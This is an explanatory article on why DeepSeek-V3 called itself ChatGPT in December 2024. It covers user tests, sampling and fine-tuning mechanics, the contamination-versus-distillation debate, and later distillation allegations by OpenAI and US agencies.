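# DeepSeek-V3's claims to be ChatGPT in December 2024 and the explanations offered for them

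## What did DeepSeek-V3 say about itself, and how often?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which it introduced itself as ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, or as GPT-4, a model behind that chatbot. It also answered questions about DeepSeek's programming interface with instructions for OpenAI's. A paper from the month before, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), used the term "identity confusion" for cases where a language model names another model or company as itself or its maker. Some observers blamed the amount of ChatGPT text on the web. Others suspected DeepSeek of deliberately training V3 on ChatGPT's answers. Choosing between these explanations depends partly on how regularly V3 made such mistakes, and there is little early evidence about that.

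### A cheap rival to GPT-4o

DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek (2024) reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The company also published the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run V3 outside DeepSeek's control. According to The Decoder, the licence permits commercial use but bars military applications and fully automated legal services.

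V3's low training cost caught the industry's attention. DeepSeek-AI (2024) estimated in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the computing cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and trial runs. Even so, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours on its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's benchmark results, V3 performed roughly as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek planned to charge $1.10 per million tokens of output, while Anthropic charged $15.

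A small company that matches the leaders at such a low price has either done very good engineering or used work that others had already done, for example by training on a rival's answers. Nobody outside DeepSeek could rule that out, because the company described its 14.8 trillion training tokens as "high-quality and diverse" and, as Willison remarked, gave no further details. The American broadcaster CNBC soon connected the low cost with the model's claim to be ChatGPT. According to a post reproduced in *DeepSeek v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, CNBC's coverage mentioned both V3's low cost and the possibility that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT outputs, and cited the model's claim as the reason for thinking so.

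Understanding the dispute requires knowing how such a model is made. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet act as an assistant. Fine-tuning on example questions and answers then teaches it to act as one. DeepSeek followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used for training, or less than 0.2%. An operator can also give an assistant a name at the moment of use through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation.

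Critics suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means deliberately training one model on the outputs of another. The practice is common and often innocent. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) gives the example of companies that want a model small enough to run on a phone, and DeepSeek openly distilled reasoning skill into V3 from a model of its own. Doing the same with ChatGPT would be different because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs.

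### The first days

The earliest recorded case of DeepSeek-V3 misidentifying itself came before DeepSeek had announced the model. On 25 December the weights appeared online without documentation, while some users already had access to the model through DeepSeek's chat site and API. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, reported that the first time he asked "what model are you?", it replied that it was "based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture". He then asked "what deepseek model are you?", which named the developer, and it replied that it was DeepSeek-V3, "created exclusively by DeepSeek".

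After the release, similar reports spread on X and Reddit. Neowin recorded a typical exchange, in which V3 answered "What model are you?" with "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." Other people got a different result. When Riley Goodside, who is well known for testing language models with unusual prompts, asked several models a similar question, V3 and Claude Sonnet named themselves correctly and several others did worse. Based on his test, the screenshots of V3 calling itself ChatGPT might have been flukes or forgeries.

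Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, then asked V3 repeatedly what it was, which most people posting screenshots had not done. On 27 December he wrote on X that the behaviour "actually reproduces as of today". V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. Beyer added that this gave a rough idea of part of DeepSeek's training data. Almost everyone who later gave a figure for how often V3 misidentified itself in its first week was repeating his count.

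The technology news site TechCrunch ran its own tests and published the results the same day. Danshyna (2024) summarises the article in *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT* and reports that V3 identified itself to the reporters as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023. The Hong Kong site unwire.pro, also crediting TechCrunch, added that V3 gave instructions for using OpenAI's programming interface when asked about DeepSeek's, and that it told some of GPT-4's jokes with the same punchlines.

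These two findings concern more than the name V3 gave itself. Its instructions described another company's product, so V3 was also wrong about what DeepSeek sells. The jokes are harder to interpret, because two models may share a joke if one learned it from the other's outputs or if both learned it from the same web pages. Neither summary gives the wording of a joke or the number of attempts it took to get a match. The outside experts TechCrunch consulted agreed that V3 had probably been trained on ChatGPT text but disagreed about whether that could have happened by accident.

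Neither company answered journalists' questions at the time. During those days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that copying something that works is fairly easy, while trying something new and risky without knowing the outcome is extremely hard. Danshyna reported the remark as part of the DeepSeek story, which is a natural reading given the timing. But Altman named no company and alleged no particular act in it, so the remark is at most evidence of his mood.

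### What five answers out of eight can show

Five out of eight is 62.5%, but eight answers are too few to give a precise rate. If V3 had a fixed chance of claiming to be ChatGPT under Beyer's conditions, and the eight answers were independent, then Beyer's result is compatible with any chance from about 24% to about 91% (the exact 95% confidence interval). At the lower end, five or more claims in eight answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, five or fewer would be equally rare.

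So the test cannot show that ChatGPT was V3's more usual answer. A model that named ChatGPT exactly half the time would still do so in five or more answers out of eight in 36% of such tests. But the count does rule out a rare mistake. If V3 had made it only one time in ten, a result like Beyer's would occur about once in 2,300 tests. The correct answer Goodside received is consistent with Beyer's result, because a model that called itself ChatGPT 62.5% of the time would still give the right name three times in eight.

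The same model can give both answers because language models generate text by random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "ChatGPT" and "DeepSeek" both have a substantial probability after the opening words of an answer, the model will call itself ChatGPT in some conversations and DeepSeek in others. It then predicts the rest of the answer from text that already contains the name, which is why each version reads as confident and consistent.

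A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. If two names split the probability 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1, the split becomes roughly 79 to 21 at 0.3, and near zero the model picks the leading name practically every time. Two websites running the same weights at different temperatures can therefore see quite different rates of confusion.

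When DeepSeek released a revised version of V3 in March 2025, it explained that its own site and app ran the model at a temperature of 0.3, and that its API silently converted a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3, so a tester could unknowingly report the wrong temperature. The release notes also give the system prompt for the official site and app, which begins by stating, in Chinese, that the assistant is DeepSeek Chat and was created by DeepSeek. The notes describe the March version, so they don't establish what system prompt the site used in December. If it was similar, visitors to the site would have seen the right name more often than developers who sent V3 a question without a system prompt.

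An experiment on other models shows how far such a line can shift the result. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined ways for customers to detect a provider that secretly swaps one model for another, including asking the model what it is. They put identity questions to several open models 500 times each at a temperature of 0.6 and searched the replies for the names of the model family and its developer. When they gave three of the models a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, correct identifications dropped substantially, although a model occasionally contradicted the prompt and named its real developer. Asking V3 the same question 500 times under fixed conditions would have shown how often it claimed to be ChatGPT, to within about four percentage points either way.

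A screenshot seldom includes the temperature or the system prompt, and it may cut off earlier turns in which the user mentioned ChatGPT. The language of the question can matter too. Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, had sometimes identified itself as a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The biggest problem is that people have little reason to post correct answers. If a thousand people asked V3 and it was wrong 5% of the time, fifty of them would have a striking screenshot to post. A feed full of such screenshots looks much the same whether the true error rate is 5% or 90%. Beyer's results are valuable because he reported the three correct answers along with the five wrong ones, though the text of his post gives neither the temperature nor the system prompt.

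Because V3's weights are open, it can be tested outside DeepSeek's own service, where the company's servers could not be secretly passing questions on to OpenAI. The appendix of *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a study of the traces that training data leaves in a model's writing, shows V3 calling itself ChatGPT while running on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. This is a single example, but it suggests that the confusion was in the weights. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and it gave V3's usual answer, that it was based on the GPT-4 architecture. V3's claim to be GPT-4 could therefore have come from text that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, which makes the version number less useful for dating the ChatGPT text in V3's training data.

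### TechRadar's test in early 2025

Claims to be ChatGPT made news again after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is built on V3 and is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, the journalist Lance Ulanoff described asking DeepSeek's chatbot, "Are you smarter than Gemini?" After 19 seconds of "thinking", it wrote that the question was "comparing me (which is ChatGPT) to Gemini", and later referred to "Myself (ChatGPT)". A colleague then asked in a separate conversation, "Are you ChatGPT?" The chatbot said no and identified itself as DeepSeek-V3.

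Ulanoff presented the first answer as possible proof that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's models. But the 19 seconds of thinking suggest that R1 wrote it, so it may not be evidence about V3. According to DeepSeek's advice on running R1, which a user copied to a Chinese programming forum under the title *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*, the official site and app used no system prompt and a temperature of 0.6. If those settings applied to Ulanoff's conversation, no system prompt told the model its name, and its answers were sampled more randomly than under the settings DeepSeek later described for V3.

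The questions in the two TechRadar conversations also differed. Ulanoff's referred to "you" in the middle of a comparison between chatbots, which left unclear who "you" was. His colleague asked a yes-or-no question that named ChatGPT. Willison had seen the same difference on Christmas Day, when including the word "deepseek" in his second question was enough to get the model to give the right name.

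## How does a language model come to give another model's name?

A language model has no record of its own name to look up. When a user asks "What model are you?", it predicts a likely continuation, just as it would for a question about the capital of France. DeepSeek could have sold V3 under another brand without changing its replies. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* attributed identity confusion mostly to poor fine-tuning. A model that learns nothing about its identity during fine-tuning may fall back on patterns from its pre-training text, which contains many references to other companies' models.

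### A name is a prediction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who it is, and the reply so far reads "I am". The table gives the probability of each possible next word. All the numbers are invented, and each name counts as a single token.

| Next word | Base model | After fine-tuning, familiar question | After fine-tuning, unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60% | 3% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 5% | 96% | 28% |
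| Claude | 5% | under 1% | 4% |
| anything else | 30% | 1% | 23% |

Between the table's first and second columns, the developer fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples in which the answer to "Who are you?" begins "I am DeepSeek". Each example raises the score of "DeepSeek" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word beforehand. Because p starts at 5%, the first increases are close to the maximum, and the early examples account for most of the total rise. In the table, the score ends up 6 points higher relative to every other word. This multiplies the odds of "DeepSeek" by e^6, or about 400, and raises its probability from 5% to about 95%.

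The last column is for a question, such as the TechRadar journalist's "Are you smarter than Gemini?", that is unlike the ones in the fine-tuning examples. Here the same fine-tuning raises the score by only 2 points, which multiplies the odds by about 7, and "ChatGPT" is still the most likely word. So a model trained to give its right name can still give the wrong one when the wording changes. Putting "deepseek" in the question makes the right name more likely, because a model is more likely to produce a name that already appears in the conversation.

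A model fine-tuned on conflicting examples also learns to give both names. If 200 fine-tuning answers to the same question contain "DeepSeek" and 50 contain "ChatGPT", training error is lowest when the model answers "DeepSeek" 80% of the time and "ChatGPT" 20% of the time. The alternation that Beyer saw in V3 could have come from conflicting examples like these, or from fine-tuning too weak to override what the model had learned in pre-training.

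### Where the name comes from at each stage

A language model learns the names it might give from its pre-training data. By 2024 the web held many pages on which people had pasted ChatGPT's answers, though these made up a small part of training collections. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often "as an AI language model", a stock phrase of early ChatGPT, occurs in published collections. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, which contains 383 billion tokens gathered before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs about 730 times in Dolma, a later collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. A fine-tuning collection of only 0.65 billion tokens contains it about 1,700 times.

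If the phrase were as common in V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as it is in Dolma, V3's data would include some 4,000 copies. Those copies would be a minute fraction of the data, but text such as recipes and court rulings has almost no influence on what follows "I am" in a chatbot's reply. The name depends mainly on texts in which an AI assistant introduces itself, and in 2023 and 2024 that assistant was very often ChatGPT. This last point is inferred from ChatGPT's popularity, because nobody outside DeepSeek can count the names in V3's data.

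Fine-tuning then makes the model write as an assistant. Šekrst tested the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. Asked plain questions about its inner life, the base model wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. Most of the continuations it did write as an AI came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. Across all the prompts, fine-tuning raised the share of replies written as an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the start of an assistant's turn, the share fell to 7.1%. This model is far smaller than V3, so the percentages for V3 may differ. But the experiment suggests that a model could give a wrong name if fine-tuning teaches it to write as an assistant without also teaching it a name, leaving it to use one from its pre-training data.

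Developers therefore write identity examples by hand. One well-documented set is for Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* contains 24 such examples, repeated several times. About half concern the model's name and maker, including "Who built you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?", to which the scripted answer begins "No, I'm not ChatGPT." The rest cover topics such as empty messages, random keystrokes and the model's favourite drink. The denial was a sensible precaution because Ai2's fine-tuning data also included conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT.

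A model can learn a name from very few of these examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, counted 220 identity prompts among Tülu 3's 940,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 0.02%. Tülu 3 even overgeneralized from them, sometimes saying that Ai2 had made other companies' models. To trace the error, the researchers retrieved the 1,000 training answers most similar to the faulty one and looked for what their questions had in common. They found that 212 of the questions asked who had created an AI model, which accounts for nearly every identity prompt in the data. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by retraining Tülu 3 without the identity prompts.

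A system prompt can supply the name without any change to the weights, because the model only has to repeat what is in the prompt. The prompt that DeepSeek published in March 2025 gives a product name but no version number, so when a user asks which model is behind DeepSeek Chat, the answer still depends on what the model learned in training.

### ChatGPT text in V3's pre-training data

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the pre-training data mostly by comparison with the data for V2, the previous generation. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and programming, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and removed more redundant text. The report names no websites or web crawls, gives no cut-off date and mentions no filter for text written by AI. Without such a filter, any large crawl from 2023 or 2024 would include some of ChatGPT's writing. ChatGPT text that enters training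 data without anyone having chosen it is called contamination. DeepSeek acknowledged in 2025 that some web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

V3 may not have needed to train on ChatGPT's outputs to give instructions for OpenAI's programming interface. Programmers have published a lot of code and documentation for that interface, and DeepSeek had just increased the share of programming material in V3's training data. *I'm Spartacus* puts this kind of mistake in a separate category, "reference confusion", and links it to general training data full of references to popular services. The wrong instructions are therefore weaker evidence of training on ChatGPT's outputs than the wrong name is.

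To estimate how much of the web AI had written, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They ran two AI-text detectors and corrected for the errors of both, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was roughly 11% then, just after V3's release. Among .com pages, it was 7.0% in February and March 2024.

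V3's share of AI text was probably below 11%, because DeepSeek must have collected the data before a pre-training run that took almost two months, and developers usually include older crawls too. But English made up a large part of V3's data, and AI text is more common in English. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that it made up about 16% of English-only pages in January 2025. Their figures also count any text edited by a language model, whichever company made the model, and most of those pages would never mention ChatGPT.

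The share of AI-written text varies widely between sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI text on Reddit, collects earlier estimates: about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, and roughly 40% of contributions on Medium and Quora. These estimates use different detectors and cover different periods, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a collection that drew heavily on question-and-answer sites would have contained much more chatbot writing than one drawn from government pages, where Visokay and colleagues put the share at 2.5% in early 2024.

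TechCrunch's article on V3 cited an estimate that AI could have generated 90% of the web by 2026. That was far too high, as the measured share in August 2026 was about a quarter of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages. The estimate would look better if it covered only new pages, since the archive still holds many pages from before ChatGPT, but TechCrunch applied it to the whole web. The contamination explanation doesn't depend on the estimate, because a few thousand pages on which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT might be enough to make that the most likely name for a model to give, even if people wrote nearly everything else.

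ChatGPT's conversations also circulate in ready-made collections, including WildChat and ShareGPT. ShareGPT grew out of a site where users posted their chats. Developers have used these collections openly. For example, LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* describes Vicuna, an early open chatbot, as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. DeepSeek's account of V3's data mentions neither collection. If a crawler had picked up copies of these files along with millions of other pages, that would be contamination. If an engineer had downloaded them to teach V3 to answer like ChatGPT, that would be distillation. In either case, V3 would have trained on the same text and might have learned to call itself ChatGPT.

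### From DeepSeek-V2.5 to V3

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, going through them twice. It divided them into reasoning problems, such as mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, and everything else, including creative writing, role-play and simple questions. An internal version of R1 wrote the first answers to the reasoning problems. These were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine R1's methods with a more concise style, and kept the best of their answers. For the other questions, V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

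Most of V3's fine-tuning answers were thus synthetic data, meaning text written by a model instead of a person, but DeepSeek says it used its own models. V3 could still have picked up ChatGPT's name this way. Suppose V2.5 had learned to call itself ChatGPT, from the web or from its own fine-tuning. Some of the simple questions given to V2.5 would have asked what it was, or led it to mention itself in passing. If it answered as ChatGPT and an annotator approved the answer, V3 would have learned the name from V2.5, without any new contact with ChatGPT.

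This route is an inference, because DeepSeek has not published the 1.5 million examples and does not mention wrong names when describing V2.5's role. Annotators checking for accuracy should have caught a direct "I am ChatGPT", because they presumably knew whose model they were working on. A passing "as a model trained by OpenAI" in the middle of a long answer about something else would have been easier to miss. R1's answers seem a less likely source, since solving a mathematics problem seldom requires giving the solver's name.

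The number of bad examples needn't have been large. Tülu 3 learned who made it from 0.02% of its fine-tuning data, and the same proportion of V3's would be about 350 examples. Ai2's examples were consistent and directly about the model's identity, so stray mentions of ChatGPT would each have had less effect. But they would have reinforced a name that V3 probably already favoured after pre-training, and DeepSeek's description of the fine-tuning data mentions no identity examples that would have counteracted them.

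Reinforcement learning may not have corrected the mistake either. For questions without a fixed right answer, DeepSeek scored V3's replies with a second model, called a reward model, which it built from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints. DeepSeek also used V3's votes on answers as feedback. If V3 called itself ChatGPT after fine-tuning, graders made from the same model would have been poorly equipped to mark that answer down.

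## Was the ChatGPT text picked up by accident or used on purpose?

DeepSeek had published little about V3's training data, so the experts reporters consulted in December 2024 could argue only from the model's behaviour and from what other developers had done.

### The first opinions

In TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, Mike Cook, a research fellow at King's College London, said V3 was obviously "seeing raw responses from ChatGPT at some point", but it wasn't clear where. He said this could have been accidental, but that some developers do train directly on other models' outputs to use their knowledge.

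Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, leaned further towards distillation. The web is full of AI text, she said, but models that trained on it by accident "would not necessarily demonstrate outputs reminiscent of OpenAI customized messages". She added that distilling an existing model saves money, which attracts developers regardless of the risks, so she would not be surprised if DeepSeek had partly relied on OpenAI's models.

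TechCrunch thought it possible that DeepSeek had trained the model directly on ChatGPT's output, but more likely that a lot of ChatGPT and GPT-4 text had made its way into the training set. The second explanation doesn't settle whether the text was included on purpose, because the many public datasets of GPT-4's writing that the article mentions could have been added by accident or by choice.

Mowshowitz wrote that V3's claims didn't have to mean anyone had trained directly on another model's outputs, because statements that an AI is GPT-4 are all over the internet. He inferred that DeepSeek's data filtering was less than ideal and that the company had not effectively trained V3 to say which model it was.

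### OpenAI's messages as evidence

Of these four, only Khlaaf offered a way to use V3's behaviour to tell the two explanations apart. By "customized messages" she presumably meant replies that OpenAI trains its models to give, such as the one in which ChatGPT introduces itself. Anyone who collects ChatGPT's answers in bulk will get many of these replies, which seldom appear on ordinary web pages. Šekrst's counts support this. For the same amount of text, the phrase "as an AI language model" is more than 9,000 times as common in the fine-tuning collection as in Dolma, the web-era collection.

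A crawler that picks up a copy of ShareGPT or WildChat and an engineer who chooses the file both get the same passages in which ChatGPT introduces itself. A few of these passages may have been enough to make V3 call itself ChatGPT, since so little other text affects the name a model gives.

A model trained deliberately on ChatGPT's answers need not call itself ChatGPT. A developer who buys or downloads those answers knows that some of them mention OpenAI, and can use a few lines of code to delete every example containing "OpenAI", "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4". Replacing the names would be riskier, since the model might then learn that DeepSeek released GPT-4. If the developer asked only for mathematics and program code, few answers would contain a name at all. A careful copier could therefore have produced a model that always called itself DeepSeek. V3's mistake suggests that somebody was careless,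 but that could have happened just as easily with a web crawl as with answers collected from ChatGPT.

Khlaaf's point about savings is a good reason to suspect any developer, but it does little to explain V3's low reported cost of $5.576 million. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning accounted for only about $10,000 of that. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers might have saved DeepSeek the wages of people to write answers, and perhaps some months of research, but the reported figure excluded both. To lower that figure much, DeepSeek would have had to put a great deal of ChatGPT text into pre-training, so that V3 learned more from each token.

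### Would copying have made V3 worse?

Cook warned that training on a rival's outputs can be "very bad" for a model's quality and lead to false answers. He compared it to photocopying a photocopy, which loses more information each time. If such training always lowered quality, V3's strong benchmark results would be evidence against copying.

The loss Cook described can occur under some conditions. Suppose an unusual fact appears in one of every 1,000 answers a model gives. A collection of 1,000 answers will miss it about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000), and when it does, a second model trained only on that collection cannot learn the fact. A third model trained on the second one's answers will miss still more. The loss builds up over many generations of copying with no fresh human text. But V3 would have been at most a few copies away from ChatGPT, and it also trained on trillions of tokens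 of web pages and books.

Developers can also train only on outputs that pass a check, so that the student model is trained on better answers than the teacher produces on average. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that several smaller models DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by R1 outperformed the versions fine-tuned by their original developers. This means that a good model can come from another model's outputs, but not that synthetic data always helps, since DeepSeek ran the comparison itself and the small models had a much stronger teacher.

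V3's results were mixed. Based on benchmarks and users' reports, Mowshowitz placed it plausibly level with GPT-4o and below Claude Sonnet. On one tester's 10,000 short instruction-following prompts, V3 scored 51.7%, GPT-4o 52% and Claude Sonnet 64.9%. V3 did much worse on AidanBench, where it ranked 22nd. That benchmark measures whether a model can keep producing different answers that still make sense. Users also complained that V3 sometimes repeated itself endlessly.

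Cook's photocopy analogy suggests that a model trained on ChatGPT's text would lose variety. But one user quoted by Mowshowitz described all of DeepSeek's models as very repetitive, and suspected either weak fine-tuning or a flaw in DeepSeek's own methods. DeepSeek also used V2.5 and R1 to write most of V3's fine-tuning answers, which could have narrowed its range even without ChatGPT's text. Mowshowitz added that low variety may raise a model's score on benchmarks with one right answer per question. V3's quality is therefore poor evidence either way. Cook's warning about false answers fits the case better, because "I am ChatGPT" and the instructions for OpenAI's interface were correct for ChatGPT but false when V3 repeated them.

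### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had trained on the web and so would have taken in any AI-generated text already there.

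V3 uses the same base model. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that the base model's training data came "exclusively" from plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek had noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and it said the base model may have acquired knowledge from other models indirectly. It also wrote that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during cooldown, the last part of pre-training. In this phase, developers make smaller adjustments to the model and often switch to their best text, so the text they choose can have a large influence.

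This is a claim of contamination, which could explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT if fine-tuning did too little to correct it. Scientific American quotes two outside researchers who found DeepSeek's denial about R1 credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without them. Tunstall's argument is good for mathematics and programming, but it barely applies to V3's everyday conversation, which DeepSeek trained by other means.

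DeepSeek's statement about V3 also covers only the base model, not the 1.5 million fine-tuning examples that taught V3 to behave as an assistant. In its technical report, DeepSeek wrote that V2.5 generated the non-reasoning answers, but it has not said whether V2.5 itself learned from ChatGPT's answers. The denial about R1 doesn't settle this, because it concerns reasoning examples. According to the same appendix, R1 reused V3's fine-tuning data for everything else, which is where an assistant would be likely to introduce itself.

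The phrase "web pages" could also cover deliberate copying. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company's disclosures one or zero on a series of indicators. DeepSeek scored zero on explaining how it acquires data, partly because its statement on V3 doesn't distinguish crawling the web from acquiring existing public datasets. A file of ShareGPT conversations would be contamination if a crawler happened to pick it up, but distillation if DeepSeek acquired it as a dataset. DeepSeek also scored zero on naming its public datasets and its web crawler. Someone had asked on GitHub for the crawler's name and received no reply.

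Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek points for describing its synthetic data, but based them on what DeepSeek said about R1. It also quotes a general disclosure in which DeepSeek mentions proprietary datasets licensed from outside providers. This is hard to reconcile with a base model trained only on web pages and e-books, unless the disclosure describes other models. A data supplier could have included ChatGPT's answers without telling DeepSeek.

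DeepSeek didn't say when it noticed the OpenAI answers in its web data. If it found them after training, their inclusion was plainly an accident. If it found them beforehand and left them in, the case is less clear, because it chose to keep text it had collected unintentionally. It could have had innocent reasons, since AI text is hard to filter thoroughly and deleting every page that mentions ChatGPT would remove a lot of ordinary news and programming advice. DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders can't check how many such answers there were or what the company did about them.

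### What OpenAI's terms forbid

OpenAI's terms forbid users from developing competing models with its products' outputs, according to TechCrunch. If DeepSeek's staff had asked ChatGPT questions and trained V3 on the answers, they would have broken that rule.

However, the rule covers what OpenAI's users do, and other people posted much of the ChatGPT text on the web. A company whose crawler copies a stranger's ChatGPT conversation from a forum has not obviously used OpenAI's product. An engineer who downloads ShareGPT to improve a chatbot is a harder case, because that would be distillation, but the conversations came from other people's accounts. So even proof that DeepSeek used ChatGPT's answers on purpose would not settle whether it had broken OpenAI's terms.

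### What OpenAI has alleged since

OpenAI's accusations began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The press reported that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also began raising the matter privately at about that time.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. The memo's main evidence, quoted in a Reuters report in The News, was OpenAI's statement that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond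 to Reuters.

These claims are about what people did, so they are better evidence of intent than anything a chatbot says about itself. But they rest on records that only OpenAI holds, and neither mentions V3 or gives a date before its release. Bloomberg described the memo as a warning about the next generation of R1. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, likewise stressed that the copying had continued over the past year. In written testimony to the same committee that April, Mahmood linked DeepSeek's first well-known distillation attack to R1 and dated it to early 2025, when V3 was already public.

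An accusation that does name V3 came from the US government in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models". They list twelve source models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Most of the other models on that list did not exist when DeepSeek trained the original V3. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared only that September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for later versions, such as the one from March 2025, so much of the accusation probably concerns those. The exceptions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were available in 2024, and either would have supplied the answer V3 gave about itself. The agencies published no account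 records, exact dates or sample outputs for DeepSeek, so readers can't tell whether the collecting began early enough to affect the December model.

The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation, but the figure never included the cost of any data. Their list of what DeepSeek was after is more useful, and includes question answering, "coach/assistant capabilities" and fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 2025 statement is about pre-training, so it and the agencies' account could both be true if the ChatGPT text in V3's base model came from the web and DeepSeek collected more of it for fine-tuning. The technical report's description of the fine-tuning data would then be incomplete.

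By late 2026 the dispute had largely moved on to newer models. OpenAI made a new accusation of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, this time against another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A month later, Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relayed a story from the technology publication The Information. Its sources, who had direct knowledge, said DeepSeek had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train its latest model, an upgraded V4.1-Flash launched on 17 October. If the sources are right, it is somewhat easier to believe that DeepSeek did the same in 2024, but a company's methods can change a good deal in two years.

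The US government has so far not blacklisted DeepSeek. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel approved adding it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had still not used the list against Chinese developers over distillation. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the government and American AI companies restricting Chinese developers' access to chips and to American models.

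## What do other models' wrong names show about the cause?

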